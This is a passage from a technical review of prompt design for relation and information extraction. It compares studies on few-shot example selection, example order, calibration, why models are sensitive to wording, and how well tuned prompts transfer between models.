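Constrained decoding also doesn't seem to remove sensitivity to wording, even though it forces outputs to fit a schema. In the letter puzzles, Nguyen and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Qwen3 8B's accuracy across prompts was 11.4 points without the constraint and 10.6 with it. When Qwen3.5 9B had to reason inside the JSON, the standard deviation was 27 points across three versions of the task description, two of which had nearly the same sentences in a different order.

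The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, SmolLM2's accuracy changed when the researchers moved it from one serving program to another.

### Which choices have repeated support?

The best-supported choice is to enforce a schema when a model often produces unreadable output. Several of these studies found that this helps, on tasks as different as auction catalogues and heart reports. The angiography results and the earlier formatting experiments on multiple-choice questions both suggest that layout matters too. But no layout has proved best in general, and the evidence that the flat template works better than the grouped one comes from a single study.

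The evidence against using character positions also comes from one study, of two very small models, but the models' miscounting is a clear reason to avoid such positions. Leaving out the label list improved results in one study of fine-tuned models, but may well worsen them for other models.

Definitions and rules for missing values are sensible precautions, but none of these studies measured the effect of either. A team can easily test a missing-value rule by running the same passages with and without it, then counting the fields the model fills that should be empty and the real values it leaves out.

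## When do examples in the prompt help?

Examples help most when they settle choices that the instruction leaves open, such as which label to use, where a name begins and ends, and how many facts to return. The first example usually brings most of the gain. Further examples can improve or worsen the output, depending on the model and how well the examples fit the text.

### What an example conveys

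Suppose a prompt's only demonstration pairs the sentence "Lise Meitner taught at the University of Berlin, in Germany" with (Lise Meitner, employer, University of Berlin). Even without an instruction, this pair conveys the task, including the label "employer" for a teaching post and the order of the three parts. It also omits the university's location, which suggests that the model should skip such facts. Given the earlier sentence about Marie Curie, a model that continued the pattern would return (Marie Curie, employer, Sorbonne) and leave out that the Sorbonne is in Paris.

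The omission is the hardest part to interpret, because one example isn't enough to tell whether the annotator was following a rule or overlooked the fact.

### Seventeen templates on the same passages

Polat and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for extraction from text, testing 17 templates on 446 passages with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4. Five templates used the plain instruction from the Panamera prompt, with no examples, one or three fixed examples, or one or three examples chosen separately for each passage. The other twelve asked for some form of reasoning first and included zero, one or three examples.

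The passages come from RED-FM, a dataset whose reference triples use only 32 relations. Each cell below gives F1 under strict matching, followed by the share of triples that were already in Wikidata:

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| One fixed example | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.14 |
| Three fixed examples | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
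| One chosen example | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.27 |
| Three chosen examples | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.29 |
| Three chosen examples, step-by-step reasoning | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.22 |

A model could find correct facts and still score zero, because strict matching requires the reference's labels and the prompt never listed the 32 relations. A true triple about the Panamera's rear-wheel drive would count as an error if the reference list didn't include it. Even the best prompt scored far below mREBEL, a system trained for this kind of extraction, which reached 0.54 on the same test.

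The Wikidata figures are less strict, but they cover only triples whose three parts the researchers' software could link to Wikidata entries. Without examples, the software linked 470 of GPT-4's triples, about 13%, and 72 of those were in Wikidata. With three chosen examples, it linked 1,515, about 52%, and 436 of those were in Wikidata. The share of all GPT-4's triples found in Wikidata therefore rose from about 2% to 15%. Much of this increase came from GPT-4 using names and relations that the software could recognise.

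Neither measure directly tests accuracy. Wikidata is incomplete, so a triple missing from it may still be correct, and one it contains may not be in the passage.

The examples also changed how much the models extracted. Mistral returned about 5 triples per passage without examples, 11 with one fixed example and 6 with three chosen ones. The number may have fallen again because the chosen examples can leave out much of what their passages mention. One example chosen for the Panamera passage is about the Atlas V rocket and mentions Lockheed Martin, Boeing and NASA, but its reference answer contains only one triple, which names the manufacturer.

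### How the examples were chosen

To choose examples, Polat and colleagues took a random 300 passages from the dataset's training portion and used a method called maximal marginal relevance. It looks for examples that resemble the new passage but not each other. A separate model first turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two passages are. In the method's usual form, the program then repeatedly adds the candidate d with the highest value of

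λ · sim(d, x) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, c)

where x is the new passage, c ranges over the examples already chosen, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the program has already chosen a passage about Audi to go with the Panamera passage. Using invented similarities, a passage about BMW has a similarity of 0.75 to the Panamera passage and 0.90 to the Audi one, so it scores 0.375 − 0.45 = −0.075. The Atlas V passage has similarities of 0.50 and 0.30, so it scores 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and the program chooses it. This choice is more useful because the rocket shows the "manufacturer" label in a different setting, while a second car company would add little.

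The results don't establish that this choice of passages caused the gain. The researchers' fixed examples covered the Amazon, the symptoms of COVID-19 and the dates of the American Civil War, and used labels such as "symptom". The chosen examples came from RED-FM itself, so they also showed the model its labels and its annotators' habits. A comparison with random passages from the same pool would have separated the two effects, but none of the 17 templates used them.

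Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, did include random examples. Their task was to choose one of eight relations between two given items in a hospital record, such as a test that reveals a medical problem. They had 1,500 labelled sentences to draw examples from and 500 to test on. These are the F1 scores in English:

| How examples were selected | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
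|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.822 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.842 |
| By similar sentence | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| By similar pair of items | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.876 |
| By a retriever trained on the relations | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.906 |

Every row draws on the same labelled sentences, so the selection of examples alone made a difference of 6 to 12 points. In Turkish translations of the same records, the difference was 6 to 15 points.

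The researchers' trained retriever learns from pairs of labelled sentences. The similarity of two sentences depends equally on their wording, their two items and their relation labels. Training adjusts the retriever so that similar sentences get similar lists of numbers. For a new sentence the relation is unknown, so the program puts half the weight on its wording and half on its two items.

A retriever like this tends to find examples with the same relation as the new sentence. The model could then score well by copying the most common label among its examples. Comparing its score with the score of a program that only copies that label would show how much the model adds.

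### When similar examples do harm

Choosing examples by similarity works poorly if the examples don't express the right relation. Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, started with one labelled example of a relation and tried several ways of adding more without human labelling. The models had to decide whether a new sentence expressed that relation. In the main test, 97% of the sentences expressed none of the candidate relations.

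| Added to the one labelled example | F1, Qwen3 4B | F1, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.220 | 0.354 |
| Four paraphrases of it | 0.135 | 0.312 |
| Four new examples written by the model | 0.254 | 0.387 |
| Four web sentences with similar meaning | 0.189 | 0.334 |
| Four web sentences with a similar grammatical link | 0.236 | 0.358 |
| Four from a mix of model-written examples and the row above | 0.266 | 0.394 |

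The paraphrases made the models too strict. Qwen3 14B's precision rose from 0.32 to 0.43, but its recall fell from 0.40 to 0.25. Five versions of one sentence seem to have made the relation look narrower than it was, so the model rejected sentences that expressed it differently.

Web sentences with a similar overall meaning were often about the same topic but didn't express the relation. This explains why selecting by sentence similarity lowered scores here but raised them in the clinical study, where people had already labelled every candidate. The better method compared only the words that link the two names grammatically. For example, given a sentence about a European group led by John Reid, it found one about a man of Scottish descent, which also links a person to an origin.

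None of the methods did better than the single example for Gemma 3 12B, and some did worse. A set of examples that helps one model can therefore hurt another, even one of similar size.

### One example or several?

In *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Vasile, Apostol and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B different numbers of randomly chosen examples. In the harder of their two tasks, the model had to find two entities in an English sentence and name the relation between them. It got all three right in 32.4% of sentences with no examples, 37.1% with one, 35.6% with three and 35.4% with five. The drop from one example to five is about 46 of the 2,717 test sentences, and a different random choice of examples might have reversed it.

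The first example mainly helped the model identify entities. The share of sentences with at least one correctly identified entity rose from 45.7% to 50.3%, while the share with the right relation rose by less than two points. The zero-shot prompt already listed and described the ten relations, so the example could add little information about them. It could still show whether to include words such as "the" in an entity.

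In the other task, the sentence came with its entities marked, and the model only had to choose the relation. Examples made almost no difference here, with F1 between 0.64 and 0.66 in every condition.

Fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples raised the first task's score to 71.9% and the second's F1 to 0.88, so a few random examples in the prompt conveyed only a small part of what the labelled data contained. In the clinical study, by contrast, all four models with well-chosen examples outperformed an older extraction system trained on the 1,500 labelled sentences, which scored 0.733. Labelled data can be more useful in a prompt than in training if a retriever finds the right sentence for each input.

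Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, used a more complicated schema with a much smaller model, SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The model had to extract concepts in eight categories from each of 300 US accident reports, quote supporting text, and link causes to effects with one of two relation labels.

| | No examples | One fixed | Four fixed | Four similar |
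|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with readable JSON | 71 | 256 | 272 | 268 |
| Replies that followed the full schema | 29 | 160 | 128 | 100 |
| F1 for concepts | 0.037 | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.323 |
| Relations returned | 129 | 281 | 743 | 651 |
| Correct relations | 0 | 26 | 31 | 25 |
| F1 for relations | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Much of the first example's benefit came from improving the format of the replies. Without the example, 71% of replies ran on until they reached the length limit, and unreadable replies were scored as containing no concepts. Among readable replies, the example also raised the share of returned concepts that were correct from 15% to 51%.

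Going from one example to four barely changed the score for concepts. It made the model return more than twice as many relations, but not many more correct ones. The apparent advantage of a single example is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. On a subset of 35 reports, SmolLM2 did slightly better on relations with four fixed examples than with one.

Examples didn't even guarantee correct labels. SmolLM2 wrote "RESULT_IN" 349 times where the schema required "RESULTS_IN", an error that constrained decoding would have prevented.

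A larger model, Qwen3 8B, needed less help with the format. On the 35 reports, all its replies were readable with or without examples. One example raised its F1 only from 0.46 to 0.51 for concepts, but from 0 to 0.35 for relations. The relation F1 fell to 0.24 with four fixed examples and 0.27 with four similar ones, though these differences are also uncertain because the subset has only 77 relations.

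The aviation results also suggest that leaving a category out of the examples can make a model worse at extracting it. The single example contained no human, technical or environmental factors. Adding it lowered SmolLM2's F1 for human factors from 0.036 to 0 and for environmental factors from 0.066 to 0.005, although the overall score rose eightfold. The four fixed examples included four human factors, and F1 for that category reached 0.16. The retrieved examples had about half as many human factors and twice as many environmental ones, and F1 fell for human factors and rose for environmental ones. Nanyonga and colleagues didn't vary the categories independently, so other differences between the examples may have contributed. Still, it seems wise to include every category at least once.

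There is no single best number of examples. Chakma and colleagues compared prompts with four and nine examples, using eight methods to select them. With every method, going from four examples to nine improved the smaller Qwen3 model's results and worsened the larger one's.

Hundreds of examples can still help if the prompt is long enough to hold them. In *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025), a classification study, a Gemini model's F1 rose from 0.69 with 6 examples to 0.77 with 600. When other models disagreed with the reference labels, the researchers usually found the models' explanations convincing, so some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits.

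### Do reasoning steps improve the examples?

With three chosen examples, the reasoning templates in the 17-template study had F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.10 or 0.11 for the plain instruction. Depending on the method, the model listed the entities, their types and the possible relations before the triples, drafted and checked the triples, wrote down background knowledge first, or alternated between "thoughts" and "acts". Polat and colleagues conclude that extraction may be more like converting a format than solving a problem.

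That conclusion is plausible, but the test had flaws. The printed example of the draft-and-check method rejects (Airbus A380, manufacturer, Airbus) as false, then gives the same triple, with a capital M in "Manufacturer", as the final answer. Replies from Mistral and Llama also had a limit of 512 tokens, which a long explanation could use up. The limit can't fully explain the ranking, because the ranking was similar for GPT-4, which had 2,000 tokens.

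Aidynkyzy and colleagues found small gains from adding a very short explanation after each example's label. The explanation only restated the label, as in "because treatment [beta blocker] is administered for the problem [hypertension]". Compared with the same kind of examples without explanations, F1 in English rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points for three models and fell by 1.2 points, equivalent to six sentences out of 500, for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Having the models generate and answer their own questions about each example lowered F1 by 6 to 9 points for three of the four.

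### Order and bias toward certain answers

A single example can make a model less sensitive to a prompt's layout, as with the Mistral base model discussed earlier. But using several examples adds another source of variation, which is their order. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that changing only the order of the examples could move results from nearly the best published to random guessing. The effect appeared in models of every size tested and with different sets of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not work well for another, which is an early sign that prompts may transfer poorly.

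People often use few-shot prompts because they have little labelled data, which makes it hard to find a good order for the examples by testing every one. Lu and colleagues instead had the model generate its own test inputs and compared orders by the entropy of its answers. If an order makes the model give nearly every input the same label, the entropy is low and the order is probably a bad one. They report a 13% relative improvement for GPT models across eleven text classification tasks.

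Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced the instability to GPT-3's bias toward answers that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in its training text. Reordering the examples changes which answer comes last, and therefore which answer the model is more likely to give.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and corrects for it. The researchers keep the examples in place but replace the real input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows must come from the rest of the prompt or from training. In its simplest form, the correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input:

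corrected score(y) = P(y | examples, x) / P(y | examples, "N/A")

Suppose a model has to choose between "employer" and "residence". It gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real sentence, so it would answer "employer" for that sentence. Dividing the sentence's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives corrected scores of 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. The answer becomes "residence" because the sentence made that label more likely than it was with no content.

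Zhao and colleagues reported that calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it depend less on the choice of prompt. Their tests included classification, fact retrieval and information extraction, according to Hecate He (2021) in the trade publication *Synced*. But the method is hard to apply to a modern extraction prompt because, like the POSIX index, it needs probabilities that many commercial services don't supply. A model that writes a list of triples also has too many possible answers to correct the probability of each one.

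These experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the size of the effects may not hold for current models. But *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of changing the examples and reordering them, and found that order was still important and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, may need examples less. The recent evidence comes from classification and reasoning tests, so it applies only indirectly to extraction.

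In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), adding four examples to the prompt usually improved GPT-5.2's classification scores by only 1% to 3%. In classifying news topics, for instance, its F1 rose from 86.7 to 88.1. The gain was close to 4% for detecting sarcasm, where people may disagree about what counts as sarcasm. Qwen3 8B often gained more than 10%, but lost about 4% on one test of sorting questions by type.

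Examples did more harm in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in everyday situations with altered rules. DeepSeek-R1 was right every time without examples but only 88% to 98% of the time with them, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, also fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed at 97% or higher throughout.

Worked solutions don't seem to teach strong models to reason better either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave models eight solved problems, selected in various ways, and in most cases the models did no better than with no examples. Changing the number of examples rarely helped. The paper concludes that the examples mainly showed the models how to format their answers.

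An extraction prompt often needs to convey format and labelling conventions, which a model can't work out by reasoning about the passage. With a reasoning model, it is sensible to start by stating the labels and rules in the instruction. A team can then add one example without written-out reasoning, and keep it only if it improves results on the team's own documents.

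## Why do prompts with the same meaning give different answers?

Researchers have proposed three explanations: the prompt leaves the task unclear, the model represents equivalent prompts differently, and the template changes how the model combines the words of a question. All three can be true at once. The first has the clearest practical support, because spelling out the task often reduces the differences between answers. The other two describe what happens inside the model, but researchers can't yet use them to predict which wording will fail.

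### Prompts that leave the task open

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones on each of seven datasets. For classifying film reviews, a minimal prompt is the review followed by the words "My feedback to the film is". A fuller prompt asks for the sentiment and lists the permitted answers, "negative" and "positive". The comparison covered five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

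Most words that could follow "My feedback to the film is" aren't labels. When the researchers let the models write freely after minimal prompts, accuracy was often no better than random guessing, because the models just continued the text. Likelihood scoring avoids this by picking the most probable label. But under minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the labels probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. If "negative" has a probability of 0.00002 and "positive" 0.00001, this method records "negative", although the model would almost certainly have written something else. A slight rewording can reverse which label is more probable when both probabilities are this small.

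On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 points across the fuller ones. The fuller prompts raised average accuracy by about 3 points, so their main benefit was stability.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the instructions. All ten fuller prompts for multiple-choice questions end with the cue "Answer:", while the minimal ones end in several ways, including "I think it is" and a bare line break. Because the scoring uses the next token, the different endings alone could produce much of the variation.

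Fuller prompts also didn't always help. On a dataset of news topics, every model did worse with fuller prompts than with minimal ones. The base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also did worse with fuller prompts on the other text classification tasks. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models may handle longer instructions poorly.

Prompts were usually more accurate when the model gave the labels higher probabilities. The correlation was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. An engineer with access to the probabilities could use them to spot a poor prompt without labelled data, though less reliably on models where the correlation is weaker.

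Adding two examples per label gave the most consistent improvement. Calibration, the correction based on an empty input, helped almost as much, but using both methods together added little, which suggests that they fix the same problem. This fits the extraction results, where the first example mainly showed the model the format and the labels.

The researchers also tested whether the models' internal layers contained the right answer when their replies did not. They trained a separate classifier to predict the correct label from the numbers inside each layer. For film reviews and news topics, the classifier was nearly as accurate with minimal prompts as with fuller ones, so the layers still held the information needed to answer. On multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts lowered its accuracy by about ten points, so a vague prompt can impair a model's processing of the question as well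 as its reply.

These tests used classification, but extraction without a list of relation labels leaves even more choices open.

### Equivalent prompts drift apart inside the model

Two complete, clear prompts can still give different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain this by treating a language model as a mathematical function. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes from its slope at the starting point:

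log P(y|h₁) − log P(y|h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y|h₀) · Δh

Here y is the next token, such as the correct answer. The gradient ∇log P(y|h₀) gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The size of the change then has an approximate upper limit:

|log P(y|h₁) − log P(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log P(y|h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars around a list of numbers mean the square root of the sum of their squares. If equivalent prompts had nearly identical hidden states, ‖Δh‖ would be close to zero and rewording would have almost no effect.

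The limit is only a maximum, so a rewording can change the hidden state without changing the token's log probability. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient of the log probability is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. A rewording that changes the state by (0.3, 0.4) raises the log probability by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which makes the token about 1.65 times as probable. A rewording that changes the state by (0.4, −0.3) moves it just as far but changes the log probability by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

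Liu and Chu measured both parts of the limit in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

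That contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers scaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before comparing them, but apparently didn't do this for the language models. Hidden states tend to grow longer in later layers, which increases the distances between them even if their directions stay the same. The Taylor estimate is also reliable only for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small.

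To test whether the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. For Qwen1.5 4B on school science questions, the two prompts' log probabilities for the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. All eleven models showed the same pattern. But the later layers compute their output from the state they receive, so giving them the other prompt's state was almost certain to bring the outputs closer.

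A better test of the theory is whether it correctly ranks different kinds of prompt changes. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by formatting changes and then paraphrases. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos also lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, models with a higher limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is weak support because each family had only two or three models.

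Further evidence suggests that models represent wording as well as meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites work by Aissi and colleagues, who found that models' hidden states for prompts cluster more by shared words than by shared meaning.

### The template changes how the question's words combine

A model's answer depends on combinations of words as well as on individual words. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how a template affects these combinations. They first define a score v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. They then mask different words in the question and see how the score changes. For two words, the effect of the combination is:

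I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Suppose the scores are 1.5 with both words, −0.8 with only "green", −0.9 with only "hand" and −1.0 with neither. The combination adds 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 2.2, so most of the evidence for the answer comes from the words appearing together. For a larger set of words S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets:

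I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, and |S| is the number of words in S. The effects of all the combinations, plus the score with every word masked, add up to the model's score for the full question. A question with n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, so the method is practical only for short inputs.

The researchers changed only the template, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and kept the question and its options the same. In one question, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing the capitals barely altered the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together, which went from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from dogs to chickens.

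To compare models, Qin and colleagues average the relative change in all the important combinations:

relative change = |I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the effects of one combination under two templates. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. With the rounded figures above, the stable combination scores about 0.02 and the unstable one scores 2. The 50 open-weight models tested averaged between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the most stable model had large internal changes.

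Many of these changes don't affect the answer. In the cases the researchers examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important combinations were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The researchers' measure can locate a change, but it can't explain why a capital letter disturbs the combination.

Results from ordinary accuracy tests also suggest that a template's effect depends on the question. Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from some templates suiting certain examples better than others, and on two of the language tests this share was above 70%. The template with the best average can therefore still be a poor choice for many examples.

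Qin and colleagues' data are also a problem for the hidden-state explanation. They compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning lowered the sensitivity score in 14 pairs but reduced the distance between hidden states in only nine. Distance alone therefore seems a poor measure of sensitivity. This result doesn't refute Liu and Chu's formula, which also depends on the gradient.

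### Are stable answers more accurate?

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2024), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found that models tended to be more accurate with prompts that made their answers more stable. They tested stability by altering words in the input rather than the instruction, and measuring the share of versions that did not produce the most common answer.

The researchers tested several kinds of prompts on six models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. Across combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.88 when the software picked tokens at random from the most probable ones, and −0.55 when it always picked the most probable token.

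This relationship could help identify poor prompts without labelled data, but it doesn't always hold. Adding background facts to the prompt cut GPT-3.5's sensitivity on a test of common sense from 0.31 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell from 80% to 75%. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between models, since a stronger model can be both more accurate and more stable.

A model's confidence in its answers seems to matter too. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that gave their answers higher probabilities also responded more consistently to different prompts. This makes sense, because a small shift in probabilities is less likely to change the answer when one option is much more probable than the others.

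### Are larger and newer models less sensitive?

In Qin and colleagues' tests, sensitivity was lower in models that were larger or instruction-tuned, and when the prompt included examples. It was also lower in dense models, which use the whole network to process every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, or "experts".

| Comparison | Higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |
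|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B, base: 1.655 | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned: 1.473 |
| Size | Qwen2.5 0.5B: 1.684 | Qwen2.5 72B: 1.268 |
| Architecture | Qwen3 30B-A3B, mixture-of-experts: 1.580 | Qwen3 4B, dense: 1.484 |

The two Qwen3 models use a similar number of parameters per token, about 3 billion and 4 billion. Qin and colleagues suspect that a changed template sends tokens to different experts, but they didn't test this. Model size had little effect in some families. For example, the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters all scored between 1.62 and 1.64.

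The first example in the prompt usually lowered sensitivity more than later ones did. However, the printed one-shot prompts also include an instruction, missing from the zero-shot prompts, to choose the single best answer and give only its letter. Part of the drop may therefore come from clearer instructions.

All four factors mainly stabilised combinations of a few words, while combinations of many words remained unstable. The researchers report the same general trends with paraphrased instructions, so the results aren't limited to changes in capitals and punctuation.

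Earlier studies were less encouraging. The POSIX experiments found no consistent benefit from instruction tuning. Sadrieh also cites *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, which found that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B chat version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70B version, even though average performance improved. Qin and colleagues tested the same two models, and their score fell from 1.691 to 1.433. The age of the models can't explain this disagreement. More likely, the studies measured different things, since the first measured the quality of the replies and Qin and colleagues measured changes inside the model.

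Newer models aren't consistently more stable either. These are Qin and colleagues' scores for instruction-tuned models of similar size:

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2 7B: 1.691 | Llama 3 8B: 1.473 |
| OLMo | OLMo 7B: 1.587 | OLMo 2 7B: 1.629 |
| Qwen | Qwen2 7B: 1.368 | Qwen3 8B: 1.499 |

Romanou and colleagues included commercial models and measured accuracy directly. For each model, they averaged the largest accuracy drops caused by four kinds of change: damaged words, extra characters around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. The average drop was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version, so size helped there. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, lost 4.2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1, more than the much smaller Qwen3 32B, which lost 3.6.

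Larger models are therefore often more stable, but a buyer can't assume that a given new model will be. The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that instruction-tuned models may need fewer carefully written examples, but their answers can still change with the phrasing, the requested output format and the tools available.

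According to Sadrieh, one reason training doesn't remove the problem is that different phrasings of the same instruction can push a model's weights in opposite directions. In Sadrieh's experiments, at least two phrasings conflicted in this way for 57% of the weights, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. In models where all the weights were trained, methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variation for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Sensitivity to wording is therefore partly a result of how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

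### Which explanations predict that a tuned prompt will fail on another model?

All three causes are reasons to expect trouble when a prompt is moved to another model, but they suggest different remedies. A vague prompt will fail only where the two models fill its gaps differently. Suppose a prompt doesn't list the relation labels, but the model it was tuned on usually writes "employer", as the reference does. Another model might write "works at" and lose points under strict matching. Listing the labels in the prompt should help both models and may also prevent problems when a developer updates a model.

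If the hidden-state explanation is right, even a complete prompt can lose some of its advantage on a model with different weights, because both the hidden states and the gradient depend on the weights. Liu and Chu found that the effect of wording on hidden states differed even within the Qwen1.5 family. In the two smaller models, replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the hidden state more than replacing one in the first half, but in the 4B model the first half had the larger effect.

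The interaction analysis also suggests that a format tuned on a dense model may do badly on a mixture-of-experts model. Of the ten dense models that Qin and colleagues compared, nine were more sensitive to added symbols than to changed capitalization, while five of the six mixture-of-experts models showed the opposite pattern. This evidence is weak because the gaps were all below 0.1 on the two-point scale.

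Neither internal explanation predicts how much accuracy a tuned prompt will lose on a new model, or whether it will still beat an untuned prompt there. None of these experiments involved tuning a prompt on one model and then running it on another, so answering those questions requires direct tests of transfer.

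## Does a prompt tuned on one model work on a different model?

A prompt tuned on one model often still beats an untuned prompt on another, but it usually loses part of its advantage and sometimes lowers performance. The most detailed test on knowledge extraction used models from 2018 and 2019. Tests on current models cover other tasks, such as chess and logical reasoning, and their results conflict, partly because researchers measure success in different ways.

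### Two yardsticks

Engineers tune a prompt on a source model and then run it on a target model. A native prompt is one tuned on the target model itself. If S(p) is the target model's score with prompt p, two numbers describe how well the move worked:

gain = S(moved prompt) − S(plain prompt)

shortfall = S(native prompt) − S(moved prompt)

The plain prompt is the untuned starting point, often a single sentence of instruction. A positive gain means the moved prompt does better than the plain prompt. The shortfall is how much worse the moved prompt does than the native prompt, which is tuned on the new model. The gain and shortfall add up to the native prompt's gain over the plain prompt, so gain / (gain + shortfall) is the share of that improvement the moved prompt keeps.

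A prompt tuned on one model can beat a plain prompt on a second model and still fall well short of a prompt tuned on that second model. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 averaged 74.3% with plain prompts, 80.2% with the prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3, and 93.8% with prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 itself. The DeepSeek-V3 prompts therefore gained 5.9 points over plain prompts but fell 13.6 points short of the GPT-4.1 prompts, losing about 70% of the improvement that tuning on GPT-4.1 gave.

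A small shortfall doesn't always mean that a prompt transfers well. If the plain prompt scores 60.0%, the moved one 60.2% and the native one 60.5%, the shortfall is small only because tuning hardly matters on that task. The shortfall can also be negative if the search on the target model happened to produce a poor prompt.

### The direct test on knowledge extraction

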